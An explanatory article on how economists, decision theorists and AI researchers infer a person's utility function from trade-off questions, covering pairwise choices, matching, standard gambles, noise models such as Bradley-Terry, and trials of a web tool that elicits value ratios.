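# Inferring Human Utility Functions from Stated Trade-offs

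## What a utility function is and what a trade-off question asks

A utility function is a rule that gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for the outcomes a person prefers. Nobody can observe such a function directly, so economists, psychologists and decision theorists try to infer it by asking people how much of one good thing they would give up for more of another, then fitting numbers to the answers. Finding out what someone prefers by asking structured questions is called elicitation. Mas (2025) points out in *Non-Wage Amenities* that companies increasingly rely on conjoint analysis, a survey form of elicitation, to decide which benefits to offer their staff.

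### Six days off or 2.6% more pay

The German railway company Deutsche Bahn asks its staff a trade-off question every year. According to the rail workers' union EVG (2025), an employee can choose six more days of paid holiday a year, one hour less work a week, or 2.6% more pay. About 137,000 employees had this choice in 2017. Of these, 58% took the holiday, 40% the money and 2% the shorter week, according to RTÉ's *German companies offer more employee flexibility*.

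Suppose a worker who already has 28 days of holiday takes the six extra days. If u stands for that worker's utility function, and the worker picked the option they preferred, then

u(current pay, 34 days) > u(current pay + 2.6%, 28 days).

From this choice, we can infer only that six days are worth more than 2.6% of pay to this worker. The value could be 3% or 10%. For a colleague who takes the money, the value is below 2.6%.

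The six days off drew 29 times as many votes as the shorter week, although the two options free up almost the same amount of time. An hour a week over some 46 working weeks comes to 46 hours, and six working days in a 39-hour week come to about 47. An analyst who had treated both options simply as "free time" would have missed most of what the staff cared about. Before fitting a utility function, an analyst has to decide what counts as an outcome, and describing the outcomes poorly can hide what people value.

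The answer also depends on how much the person already has. Maestas, Mullen and colleagues (2019), in *The Value of Working Conditions in the United States*, asked American workers to choose between imaginary jobs and estimated that ten days of paid leave, compared with none, were worth 16.4% of pay. Twenty days were worth 23.0%, so the second ten added only 6.6 percentage points. Economists call the value of a little more of something, from a given starting amount, its marginal utility. Here it falls steeply as paid leave increases.

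A single exchange rate between pay and holiday therefore describes preferences only at the point where it was measured. Mas gives another reason not to extrapolate from it. In a competitive labour market, an employer keeps adding a benefit until the last unit is worth to workers exactly what it costs to provide. Workers' willingness to pay for that last unit will be low wherever the benefit is cheap, even if the same workers would be miserable without any of it.

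### Preferences and numbers

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this person prefers X to Y". It is subjective because it belongs to a person, unlike the claim that X is better than Y, and comparative because it compares two things, unlike the claim that X is good.

The least demanding kind of utility function records only the order of a person's preferences. If someone prefers holiday to money and money to a shorter week, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent that ranking, and so do 300, 2 and 1, because the size of the gaps has no meaning. Even this requires that the person can rank every pair of outcomes and does not prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. People sometimes can't rank a pair. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of someone unable to say whether they would rather lose the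 pyramids at Giza or the giant panda.

An analyst usually needs more than a ranking of outcomes. A doctor who weighs a small chance of great harm against a likely modest benefit needs to know how large the harm is relative to the benefit. That requires a scale on which differences are meaningful, as on a thermometer, where the difference between 41°C and 43°C is the same as the difference between 27°C and 29°C. Economists once thought quantities of pleasure gave them such a scale. Around 1900 Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and economists fell back on rankings. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern in 1944, restored meaningful differences by using preferences between gambles. Their utility summarizes what a person prefers, so a high number does not necessarily mean the person will enjoy the outcome.

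Any real questionnaire covers a limited set of outcomes, such as states of health, sums of money or conditions at work, which is called its domain. Numbers fitted within one domain are meaningful on their own only if the person's preferences there are separable, that is, if they don't depend on anything outside the domain.

### Choosing, judging and endorsing

A railway worker who ticks the box for more pay rather than holiday might be expressing any of several things. The worker may think the holiday is better but would choose the money because the rent has gone up. Or the worker may judge the money better when ticking the box, but no longer endorse that judgement after a week's thought about how the last few pay rises went.

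Paul Samuelson proposed in 1938 that economists close the gap between preference and choice by defining preferences in terms of choices and dropping talk of mental states. Some economists still defend versions of this view. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives two arguments against it. First, many choices depend on beliefs as well as values. For example, a student picks a degree because of what they expect it to lead to, and if that expectation is wrong, the choice can misrepresent what they want. Second, people have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as which lottery prize they win, and researchers can learn about these from survey questions but not from observing behaviour.

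Politeness can also hide what a person prefers. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, a dinner guest called Erna declines the last apple in the bowl out of politeness, but would have taken it had there been an orange too. Someone who inferred from her refusal that she would rather have nothing than an apple would be right about how she behaves at dinner parties but wrong about her taste in fruit.

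When people judge what is good, they need not mean what is good for themselves. They care about their families, fairness and promises they have made, and these concerns affect their choices. The encyclopedia concludes that preferences cannot be tied closely to both a person's choices and that person's welfare.

The philosopher Richard Arneson describes ideally considered preferences as those a person would have after thorough deliberation "with full pertinent information, in a calm mood, while thinking clearly". This standard is attractive but hard to apply, because nobody has an easy way to work out which of a person's current preferences they would keep after such deliberation.

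### The main question formats

In a pairwise comparison, the respondent says which of two options they prefer. Maestas and colleagues showed each of 1,815 working people ten pairs of jobs. The jobs in a pair differed in pay and in two other respects, such as paid leave and the option to work from home, and respondents were to assume that everything else was the same. Each answer is easy to give but carries little information, so the method needs many answers and a statistical model to combine them. In their model, the more a job's utility exceeds the other's, the more likely someone is to pick it. Paid leave adds b to a job's utility, and pay adds d times the logarithm of pay. Giving up a share s of pay cancels the benefit of the leave when b + d × ln(1 − s) = 0, which makes s equal to 1 − e^(−b/d). The 16.4% for ten days of leave comes from this formula, with b/d at about 0.18.

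Matching gets more information from each question. The respondent adjusts one option until it is exactly as good as the other, as in "What pay rise would be just as good for you as six more days of holiday?" An answer of 4% replaces the railway's loose inequality with an equation. However, matching questions are harder to answer. Most people can say which of two jobs they would take, but few have had to name the pay rise that would make them indifferent between the two.

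In a direct ratio question, people judge how many times as valuable one thing is as another, as in "How many times as valuable to you is six days of holiday as one day?" A version with money is "How much would you need to receive to be twice as happy as $10 would make you?" If someone answers $40, four times the money brings them twice the utility, so their utility for money grows like its square root over that range. These questions involve no gambles or waiting, but using them assumes that people can sense ratios of value and that value has a natural zero, as length does but temperature in Celsius does not.

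The standard gamble brings in risk. The interviewer fixes a best and a worst outcome, then asks what chance of getting the best rather than the worst would be as good as getting a middling outcome for certain. Suppose the best outcome is full health, the worst is immediate death, and the middling one is life with severe chronic pain. The interviewer describes a treatment that either cures the pain completely or kills the patient. The respondent would accept it at a 95% chance of a cure and refuse it at 40%. The interviewer varies the chance until the respondent has no preference between taking the treatment and living with the pain, say at 70%.

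To turn that answer into a utility, the analyst assumes that a person values a gamble at the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. With death at 0 and full health at 1,

u(severe pain) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

Setting death at 0 and full health at 1 is a convention. An analyst who set them at 20 and 120 would get 90 for life with pain, and the step from pain to full health would still be three sevenths the size of the step from death to pain. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions under which a person's preferences between gambles fit such a scale. The calculation also assumes that the respondent treats a 70% chance as 70%. If it feels more like 60% to them, the same answer implies a utility of 0.6.

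Health researchers often prefer the time trade-off, which replaces risk with length of life. The respondent compares ten years in severe pain, followed by death, to a shorter life in full health. If seven healthy years are exactly as good as the ten painful ones, life with pain gets a utility of 7/10, again 0.7, provided each year counts the same. One person's answers to the two formats may differ. Somebody who dreads risk will demand very good odds before accepting the treatment, which raises the standard gamble figure. The time trade-off figure will be lower if the respondent cares little about distant years and gives them up readily.

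Different question formats can give different values in practice as well as in theory. In *Comparing Methods to Estimate Valuations of Job Attributes*, Feld, Nagy and Osman (2020) used several methods to ask job seekers in Egypt about the same sort of benefits, and the values varied substantially with the method.

### Three meanings of "recover"

When researchers say they have recovered a utility function, they may be making any of three claims, some much stronger than others.

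The most modest claim is that the function predicts further answers in the same domain. For example, an analyst uses someone's choices between pay and six days of holiday to predict their choices between pay and twelve days. Even this prediction requires more than one exchange rate. If Maestas and colleagues had measured only the first ten days of leave and doubled the result, they would have valued twenty days at nearly 33% of pay, but their respondents' answers imply 23%.

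A bolder claim is that the function predicts real decisions as well as survey answers, or choices in a different domain, as when someone uses answers about pay and holiday to predict choices about medical treatment. Maestas and colleagues tested whether survey answers about jobs predict real behaviour by returning to their respondents three years later to see whose working conditions had changed. Among people who could work from home at the start, those who still could had valued it at 9.8% of pay in the survey, compared with 4.4% for those who had since lost or given up the option. For a relaxed pace of work, the figures were 8.4% and 1.1%. But among people who had lacked a given condition at the start, the researchers generally found no reliable difference between those who later gained it and those who did not. These results moderately support using stated answers as a guide to behaviour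 at work, but provide no evidence either way about behaviour in other domains.

The most ambitious claim is that the function captures what the person really values, meaning what they would endorse after reflection. Good predictions cannot establish this. A railway worker might choose a pay rise over extra holiday every year and regret it every summer. A function that ranks the money first will predict the worker's survey answers and choices perfectly, but it will be wrong about what the worker would want on reflection, which is the holiday.

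### Why AI researchers took up the question

A system that acts for people needs some account of what they want. An AI assistant negotiating a job offer for someone has to know whether to push for more salary or more holiday, and a programmer cannot write the right answer in advance for every user. This is why researchers are interested in value learning, in which an AI system infers what people value instead of being given a fixed goal. To predict its user's answers about job offers, the assistant only needs a utility function that fits their choices in that domain. If it also manages the user's money and medical appointments, it needs one that carries over between domains. To protect users from their own mistakes, it needs one that captures what they would endorse on reflection.

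*Utility Extraction*, an entry last edited in 2020 on the AI Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, gives a more dramatic motive, the fear that an AI system might become very powerful very quickly while its goals still differed from people's. The entry describes three earlier lines of research. The first starts from a database of utility functions already elicited from other people. The second refines a rough initial estimate by working out which further information would be most useful. The third infers the function from observed behaviour instead of questions, on the assumption that people act consistently on their preferences. People often do not, and the entry concludes that methods resting on that assumption "can extract only trivial utility functions".

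## Attempts to write down one person's utility function

If behaviour reveals so little, people could question themselves instead. One proposal is a parlour game based on the philosopher William Frankena's list of things people value for their own sake, including health, knowledge, beauty, friendship, self-expression, freedom and adventure. The game's inventor cut the list to sixteen goods and hoped that a ratio for each of the 120 possible pairs would describe a person's utility function.

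Players take turns making up stories that force a choice between two goods, and each keeps a log of their answers. Someone playing alone writes two stories for each pair of goods, for a total of 240 questions, to guard against the effects of wording. In one story they gain the first good by giving up the second, and in the other they do the reverse.

In one story, an Olympic athlete's sponsor supplies a legal supplement. Taking 100 mg a day gives the athlete a perfect body but destroys their ability to express themselves in language or art. At 50 mg, both effects are half as strong. The player picks a daily dose and converts it to a ratio, so 50 mg means health and self-expression count equally.

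### Why the ratios are hard to interpret

One person who tried the athlete story chose about 80 mg for a few weeks before the most important competitions and 20 mg for the rest of the year. By the game's rules, this person values health four times as much as self-expression in some weeks and a quarter as much in others. A single ratio cannot describe these preferences, just as a single exchange rate between pay and holiday could not describe what workers want.

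Another person objected that most answers to such stories should be all or nothing. Suppose a full dose adds health worth h and takes away self-expression worth e, and both effects are proportional to the dose. A fraction x of the full dose then changes the athlete's utility by x(h − e). If h is larger than e, the athlete should take the full dose, and if h is smaller, none. An answer of 80 mg therefore can't mean that health is worth a constant four times as much as self-expression. The dose does give the right ratio in the special case where the value of each good grows like the logarithm of its amount, but the game doesn't test whether it does.

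The same critic suggested asking for an exchange rate instead, such as how many days in a hospital bed would outweigh a day of free speech. This matching question works because both sides are measured in days. Most of the sixteen goods have no such unit, so "Justice is worth twice as much as beauty" is not a definite claim until someone specifies the amounts of each. Economists who later collected about a million choices about well-being asked instead about improvements from the respondent's present position.

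The goods are also categories of values, so two people may give knowledge the same weight but want to know quite different things. Some people also dislike adventure, which a positive ratio can't represent.

Players can also reject the story. One chose to take no supplement because they spent all day at a computer and had no need to be healthier. Others replied that the question was about a top athlete whose career depended on it. But the game was supposed to measure how much players themselves value health, and a player who adopts the athlete's ambitions reports how much an athlete values it. The scoring also biases answers, because the storyteller wins an extra point whenever someone can't decide or answers exactly 50:50, which gives competitive players a reason to hide indifference.

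### Repairing ratios that do not multiply

If A is worth twice as much as B, and B three times as much as C, then A must be worth six times as much as C. Sixteen values on a common scale therefore have only fifteen independent ratios, so a perfectly consistent player could stop after answering questions about fifteen well-chosen pairs. The other 105 questions are useful as checks, because real players contradict themselves.

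Suppose a player says that A is worth 2 B and B is worth 3 C, but that A is worth 4 C. No three numbers fit all of these answers. A common repair takes logarithms, which turn ratios into differences, and looks for the values a, b and c (the logarithms of what A, B and C are worth) that make

(a − b − ln 2)² + (b − c − ln 3)² + (a − c − ln 4)²

as small as possible. The first two answers imply a gap of ln 6 between A and C, which is ln 1.5 more than the third answer allows. Least squares spreads this discrepancy evenly over the three answers, changing each by a factor of about 1.14, the cube root of 1.5. A comes out at about 1.75 times B, B at 2.62 times C, and A at 4.58 times C.

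Moss (2022) sets out the model behind this repair in *Estimating value from pairwise comparisons*. The model assumes that each item has one true value for the person, and that each answer is the true ratio of two items' values multiplied by a random error. The errors have the same typical size for every pair and are as likely to double a ratio as to halve it. All values must be positive, since negative numbers have no real logarithm.

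The most questionable assumption is that contradictions are mistakes. If the player was thinking about beauty when comparing A with B, and about usefulness when comparing A with C, there may be no single scale to recover, and the figure of 4.58 would be a compromise that doesn't match any value the player held.

Moss advises players not to try to be consistent. A player who calculates later answers from remembered ones carries the early errors forward, so averaging no longer cancels them out.

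### The Utility Function Extractor

Nuño Sempere of the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute built the Utility Function Extractor, a web application in which users state how many times as valuable one item is as another. It chooses the pairs by merge sort, a standard way of ordering a list with few comparisons, so one user covered 15 items with 36 answers instead of comparing all 105 pairs. Merge sort skips any comparison whose direction follows from earlier answers, so a user who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A cannot express all three preferences.

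The first trial appears in Sempere (2022), *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers*. Six researchers in effective altruism (EA), a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good, each spent one to two hours comparing 15 pieces of research, ranging from an internet forum comment to Claude Shannon's paper founding information theory. They ranked the items fairly similarly but disagreed widely about how much more valuable one was than another. One researcher valued the best item about 126,000 times as much as the worst, and another about four trillion times as much.

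Individuals also contradicted themselves. Misha Yagudin's step-by-step comparisons implied that one item was worth 400 times as much as another, but Yagudin put the figure at 33 when comparing the two directly. Gavin Leech's answers for one pair implied a ratio of 10 from one set of comparisons and 50,000 from another.

When Moss fitted the logarithmic model to these answers, the typical error was a factor of 2.4 to 2.8 for five of the six researchers. For Leech it was about 9, although Sempere had described Leech as generally consistent, thanks to a deliberate effort. Four outlying answers out of Leech's 36 caused most of this error, which fell to 2.4 without them.

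Moss also measured agreement among the six and was impressed to find 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement. Sempere had found the same data disappointing. Both reactions make sense, because when values range over many powers of ten, people can agree on which items are near the top and still differ tenfold about the value of any one of them. A tenfold difference matters a lot to someone deciding what to fund. Even Leech's answers alone left the value of Shannon's paper uncertain by a factor of about a thousand.

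The result also depends on how the answers are combined. Sempere picked a reference item, multiplied the ratios along every steadily rising or falling chain from each item to the reference, and took the geometric mean of the products. For the three answers about A, B and C, this method makes A worth 4.9 C if C is the reference, but 6 C if B is. Least squares gives 4.58 C with either reference.

The numbers reflect beliefs as well as values. Linch Zhang, a participant, commented afterwards that they had little intuition for how much difference a piece of research had made unless they had thought about it deeply. Leech defended a 100-billion-fold gap between a short wiki entry and the book *Superintelligence* by multiplying three guesses: the entry had 100,000 times fewer readers, dealt with an issue 1,000 times less important, and made 1,000 times fewer new points. Two people with the same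 values could disagree about any of these guesses. Some participants were also unsure what "value" was supposed to mean.

*An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy's 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022) describes a second trial, which tested whether each person's estimates would stay consistent when the method changed. Six researchers judged nine grants made by Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. Most first used the Extractor, this time giving ranges instead of single numbers. They then compared each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, and compared the reference grants with a year of work by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano.

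Five people used both methods, and a person's two 90% ranges for the same grant often did not overlap. For five of the grants, this happened in 9 of 25 cases, and two of the people accounted for eight of the nine.

After an hour's discussion, the participants divided about 100 points among the grants, and their new ranges mostly overlapped. But wide ranges overlap easily, and one person's range for a grant to Oxford University ran from 0.1 to 1,000. The participants had also just heard one another's arguments, so they may have been responding to better information or to social pressure. Sempere treats the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy and suggests comparing the results with those of a separate group.

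Sempere recruited friends and colleagues with good judgement and relevant knowledge, so we can't infer from the trials how consistent people are in general. The trials are better evidence about the method, because if people who are comfortable with numbers contradict themselves by a factor of ten within an hour or two, a procedure that relies on error-free answers is unlikely to work for the public. Neither trial compared the fitted values with decisions the participants later made.

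### Fitting a function to simple choices

A toy computer experiment used pairwise comparisons instead of ratios. Its Bradley-Terry model turns A's lead in utility over B into a chance of choosing A:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u(A) − u(B)))).

If two items have equal values, each has a 50% chance of being chosen over the other. If one item's value is higher by 1, its chance is about 73%. The experimenter generated artificial choices between items in an ordered list, then trained a neural network to assign the items values that made those choices as likely as possible. The network recovered the order, even when 10% of the choices were random. When the experimenter made some preferences circular, the network gave the items involved nearly equal values.

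No human answered these questions, so the experiment tests the fitting procedure, not people's consistency. The procedure needs occasional errors to measure the gaps between items. If someone always chooses A over B, a gap of 10 fits their choices slightly better than a gap of 5, and a gap of 20 fits better still.

A program can find a best-fitting utility function for any set of choices, even incoherent ones. Someone might always prefer vanilla to chocolate, chocolate to mint, and mint to vanilla. The model then rates the three flavours equally and gives each option in a pair a 50% chance of being chosen, although the person's choices are perfectly predictable. Before trusting a fitted function, an analyst should at least check that it predicts choices better than guessing.

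### Comparisons across different parts of life

*Post your utility function*, an online discussion, opens with a one-person trial. The author listed things they wanted, gave each a number of points, and then considered whether they would trade X for Y, or Y for X. Often they would make neither trade. Things in the same area of life were fairly easy to compare, but things in different areas usually weren't.

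One commenter suggested that people refuse fair swaps in both directions because they feel a loss about twice as strongly as an equal gain. If so, they should usually accept several Ys for one X. The author had tried offering this and still found most of the pairs incomparable.

Two months later, the author reviewed their progress, found great success in some areas and none in others, and decided the numbers had been completely wrong. Progress is a poor test of the numbers because it depends on how hard a goal is as well as on how much someone wants it.

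The author invited others to post their own utility functions, but few did. *How to determine your utility function*, a later attempt, gave a sum of things its writer valued, including life, happiness, freedom and beauty, with a large penalty for human extinction and extra weight for the writer and people close to them. The function contained no numbers. A commenter warned that people tend to start with a utility function that sounds good to others.

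The difference between near and distant comparisons also appears when people compare projects at work. In a discussion of *Relative value functions*, a later development of the Extractor's idea, a contributor says it is often fairly easy to put similar projects, such as two conferences in different cities, into the same "currency".

Attempts confined to a narrow domain have gone better. The psychologist Louis Thurstone recalls in *The Measurement of Value* that around 1930 he tested one person's preferences between different amounts of commodities and found the results quite encouraging. Health economists now have a method, described by Schneider, Brazier and colleagues in *Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions (OPUF)*, that can build a value function for one person, whereas the usual methods need hundreds of participants.

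ISPOR's *OPUF (Online Elicitation of Personal Utility Functions)* (2023), a workshop description from a health economics society, outlines the method. Respondents weight the dimensions of health, such as pain and mobility, value the levels within each dimension, and answer further questions that anchor the results on a scale from 0 to 1. Five dimensions with five levels each give 3,125 possible states of health, too many to ask about one at a time. The method can handle this many because someone has already divided health into levels that respondents can recognise, which nobody has done for justice or beauty.

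### Whether a comparison means anything

Being able to ask people to compare two values does not prove that there is a fact to discover. We can ask someone whether they value a candlelit dinner more than a sunset walk on the beach, but *A short dialogue on comparability of values* points out that we can also ask whether a mile is heavier than an hour. If the person can't answer, it doesn't follow that the two weigh the same. If we put the person in a room with a button for each answer, they might press one, but we would learn nothing about the weight of an hour.

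The best reply is that the answer to a meaningful question has consequences for the answers to other questions. *Pinpointing Utility* gives an example in which someone is indifferent between a tasty sandwich and a 1 in 500 chance of spending tomorrow as a whale. They are also indifferent between the sandwich and a 30% chance of sun instead of the usual rain. If the sandwich adds 1 to the utility of a normal day, the day as a whale adds 500 and the sun adds 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The person should therefore be indifferent between certain sunshine and a 1 in 150 chance of being a whale. We can test this by asking them, and they might not be indifferent.

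Consistent answers aren't enough to show a preference, because someone could answer nonsense questions consistently by always choosing the longer word. It also has to matter to the person which option they get. Someone who chooses the dinner and is sent on the walk could reasonably complain, but nobody is worse off for choosing "mile" over "hour".

Whether two goods are comparable can therefore vary from pair to pair. The researchers in Sempere's first trial each gave answers that mostly fitted a single scale to within a factor of three, and these scales covered more than seven powers of ten on average. Arbitrary answers would be far less consistent. The person who refused to swap X for Y at any exchange rate they considered has given no such evidence that X and Y are comparable.

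## What the answers of a consistent person can determine

The researchers who tried the Utility Function Extractor contradicted themselves. If a respondent never did, and would answer any number of questions, an analyst could work out more or less of their utility function depending on the kind of question.

Choices between certain outcomes reveal only how a person ranks them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates why a ranking is not enough to determine which gamble the person would take. Suppose an analyst gives four outcomes the numbers 0, 2, 4 and 5, from worst to best. An even chance of the outcomes numbered 2 and 4 averages 3, and an even chance of the other two averages 2.5, so the first gamble looks better. But numbering the best outcome 10 instead of 5 would keep the same ranking and raise the second gamble's average to 5, making the second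 gamble look better.

### Preferences between gambles

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem starts from preferences between lotteries, in which each prize has a known probability. It assumes that these preferences meet four conditions, known as axioms.

Completeness means that, for any two lotteries, the person either prefers one or finds both equally good. People sometimes can't compare two options, as with the pyramids and the giant panda, so most decision theorists require only that a person could fill in the gaps in their preferences without contradicting themselves.

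Transitivity means that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The usual defence is that people who violate it can lose money for nothing. Such a person might swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay to get A back.

Continuity means that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as getting B for certain. Many people say they would not accept any risk of death to gain $10. But they would probably cross a street to pick up a $10 note they had dropped, even though crossing carries a small risk of death.

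Independence means that swapping one prize in a lottery for another that the person likes at least as much never makes the lottery worse, whatever the other prizes are. Maurice Allais found a case where many people violate it. In a draw with 100 tickets, many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a lottery that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on the last one. If those 66 tickets instead pay nothing under both options, the choice is between $2,400 on 34 tickets and $2,500 on 33, and many people switch to the $2,500. The 66 tickets pay the same under both options each time, so by independence they should not affect the choice.

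If a person's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function u such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility, which is the average of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. Only the zero point and unit of u are arbitrary, so any other function whose expected value ranks the lotteries the same way has the form a × u + b, with a greater than zero.

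The encyclopedia's example is a person who likes Cardiff best as a holiday destination, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and who finds Bangkok exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and Cardiff at 1, Bangkok gets 0.75. We can now predict answers to questions that nobody has asked. For example, independence lets us replace Bangkok with the equally good gamble in an even chance of Bangkok or Amsterdam. If the person combines probabilities correctly, they will find that even chance as good as a 3/8 chance of Cardiff and a 5/8 chance of Amsterdam. For a list of 50 destinations, 48 such answers, one for each place between the best and the worst, would determine the person's choice between any two lotteries over the list.

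The 0.75 may not measure how much the person wants to go to Bangkok, since a dread of risk also raises the figure. The economist John Quiggin recounts in *Expected utility* (2002) that Leonard Savage warned against confusing utility derived from gambles with the older notion of utility without risk. Kenneth Arrow called the measurement of utility under certainty "a meaningless concept". Economists still use the gamble-based numbers in settings without risk, a practice Peter Wakker described as disputable.

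### Building scales from equal exchanges

Gambles are not the only way to measure the gaps between outcomes. When outcomes have several attributes, an analyst can often use one attribute as a measuring rod for another. Auriau, Belahcène and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying two piecewise linear additive value functions from anonymous preference information*, describe the additive model behind this method. The utility of an option x with n attributes is

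U(x) = u1(x1) + ... + un(xn),

where x1 is the option's level on the first attribute and u1 is the scale for that attribute.

The main requirement is that a choice between two options does not depend on attributes that are the same for both. If someone prefers a better-paid job to one with more holiday when both are an hour's journey away, they must still prefer it when both are next door. People's preferences do not always meet this requirement, as the evidence on separability shows.

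Suppose a worker earns $40,000 and has 20 days of holiday. The analyst uses the step from 20 to 25 days as the rod and asks what salary with 20 days would be as good as $40,000 with 25 days. The worker says $42,000. The analyst then asks what salary with 20 days would be as good as $42,000 with 25 days, and the worker says $44,100. Each pay rise makes up for the loss of the same five days, so in the additive model the rises are worth the same:

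u(42,000) − u(40,000) = u(44,100) − u(42,000).

One more question gives $46,305. Each answer is 5% higher than the last, so over this range the worker's utility for pay grows like its logarithm. To build the holiday scale, the analyst uses the step from $40,000 to $42,000 as the rod, and asks how many days at $40,000 would be as good as 25 days at $42,000. Suppose the answers continue like this:

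| Utility above the starting point | Pay | Holiday |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $40,000 | 20 days |
| 1 | $42,000 | 25 days |
| 2 | $44,100 | 32 days |
| 3 | $46,305 | 42 days |

We can test a prediction from these scales. A job with $42,000 and 32 days has a utility of 1 + 2, and one with $44,100 and 25 days has a utility of 2 + 1, so the worker should find them equally good. This follows from the earlier answers only if the additive model is right, so if the worker clearly prefers one of the jobs, the model is wrong.

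The analyst can choose a separate zero for each scale, but the scales must share a unit. Doubling the numbers for holiday without doubling those for pay would change which exchanges are fair.

These exchanges determine the sizes of the gaps only because the analyst has chosen to add utilities. A function that multiplies a score for pay by a score for holiday can rank every job in the same order. "Equal steps" are steps worth the same amount of something else, and they may not feel equal to the worker. Gambles may give different gaps. On the exchange scale, $42,000 is a third of the way from $40,000 to $46,305, but the worker might demand a 50% chance of $46,305 and a 50% chance of $40,000 before giving up a certain $42,000.

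Matching questions can separate two people's preferences even when the analyst does not know who gave which answer. In an example from Auriau and colleagues, two people say what price would make a car with a range of 400 km as good as one with a range of 200 km at €30,000. One says €34,000 and the other €43,000. The average, €38,500, describes neither of them. The researchers prove that a finite number of such questions can recover both people's functions, assuming that neither person makes mistakes and that each scale consists of straight segments that meet at known points.

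### What occasional slips reveal

Even someone with coherent preferences may misread an option, or see it a little differently from one day to the next. As in the toy computer experiment, these slips help to show how far apart two options are. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) likewise argues that systems that infer a person's goals from comparisons can learn only the order of the options from error-free answers, but can also learn the sizes of the gaps if the errors have a known form.

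The most common assumption about the errors is the Bradley-Terry model. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces it back to Ernst Zermelo in 1929. If P is the chance of choosing A over B, we can rearrange the formula given earlier to get the utility gap: uA − uB = ln(P / (1 − P)). If someone chooses A over B 80% of the time, the gap is ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. If they also choose B over C 80% of the time, the gap between A and C must be about 2.77, so they should choose A over C 94% of the time. As in the parlour game, the analyst can use such extra comparisons as checks.

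The same approach works for options with several attributes. *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility* (2026) shows how to fit additive functions to noisy pairwise choices, so an analyst can estimate scales for pay and holiday without asking matching questions.

The noise in a person's answers sets the unit of a Bradley-Terry scale. As *Semiparametric analysis for paired comparisons with covariates* (2026) points out, multiplying all the utilities and the noise by the same number leaves every choice unchanged. A second person with the same tastes who answers more carefully might choose A over B 94% of the time. Their estimated utility gap would be 2.77, making them appear to care twice as much about the difference as the first person.

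Adding a constant to all the utilities also leaves the answers unchanged, which matters when questions fall into separate groups. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning from people's comparisons, notes that the fitted values are comparable only between items that a chain of comparisons connects. If an analyst asked a thousand questions comparing jobs with jobs and another thousand comparing medical treatments with treatments, the answers would place each job relative to the other jobs, but not relative to any treatment.

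### How much depends on the assumed noise

An older model, developed by Louis Thurstone and Frederick Mosteller, assumes that the errors follow a bell curve. Suppose someone chooses A over B 80% of the time and C over D 99% of the time. The utility gap between C and D is 3.3 times the gap between A and B under Bradley-Terry, but 2.8 times with bell-curve errors.

We often can't determine from someone's choices which model is right. If a person chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, the bell curve model predicts that they will choose A over C 95% of the time, and Bradley-Terry predicts 94%. Even if we knew the 80% figures exactly, we would have to ask the person to choose between A and C more than a thousand times to tell the two models apart.

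In some settings, the difference between the assumed and actual errors hardly matters. *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) reports simulations in which the estimation method always assumed Bradley-Terry errors, while the artificial answers contained several other kinds of error. The results were fairly robust, but the simulations used only three two-dimensional test problems and no human respondents.

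When the model is wrong, the estimates also depend on which questions the analyst asks. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) proves that the standard procedure finds the Bradley-Terry probabilities closest to the true ones, giving more weight to pairs that appear more often in the data. Two analysts who ask the same person different mixes of questions can therefore estimate different utilities, however many answers they collect.

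*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018) explains how lopsided noise can even make someone usually choose x over y when x has the lower average utility. Suppose x seems better by 1 on 80% of days and worse by 9 on the rest. The person chooses x 80% of the time, but the average gap is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 9 = −1. In models of this kind, the person prefers y, because preference is defined by average utility rather than by how often each option is chosen. Without some assumption about the noise, we therefore can't infer anything about the preference from the choices.

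Alós-Ferrer and colleagues suggest timing the answers, since people tend to decide faster when one option is much better than the other. Suppose a person chooses x over y with probability p, which is more than half. The analyst can conclude that x has at least as high a utility as y if, at every moment, the fraction of the y choices already made is at most p/(1 − p) times the fraction of the x choices already made. This factor is 4 in the lopsided example. The person picks y quickly, because it then seems better by 9, and picks x slowly. All the y choices come before any of the x choices, so the condition fails and the analyst draws no conclusion.

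Assumptions about noise have changed the conclusions of real research. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues cite work from 2000 by Buschena and Zilberman, who analysed one set of choices between gambles in two ways. The data favoured rivals to expected utility theory when the analysis assumed errors of the same size for every question, but no rival did better than expected utility when the size could vary. Systematic errors are a further problem. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that any utilities can be reconciled with the observed choices by assuming a suitable set of default answers.

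### Whether more answers lead to the truth

In *Recovering Preferences from Finite Data*, Chambers, Echenique and Lambert (2017) do not specify a formula for the noise. They assume only that, whenever a person prefers one option in a pair, the person is more likely to choose it than the other, which rules out the lopsided case. The error rate can otherwise vary from pair to pair in almost any way. The experimenter draws pairs at random from the whole range of options, then selects from a set of candidate preferences the one that contradicts the fewest answers. They prove that this estimate converges to the person's true preference as answers accumulate, provided that the set of candidates meets two conditions.

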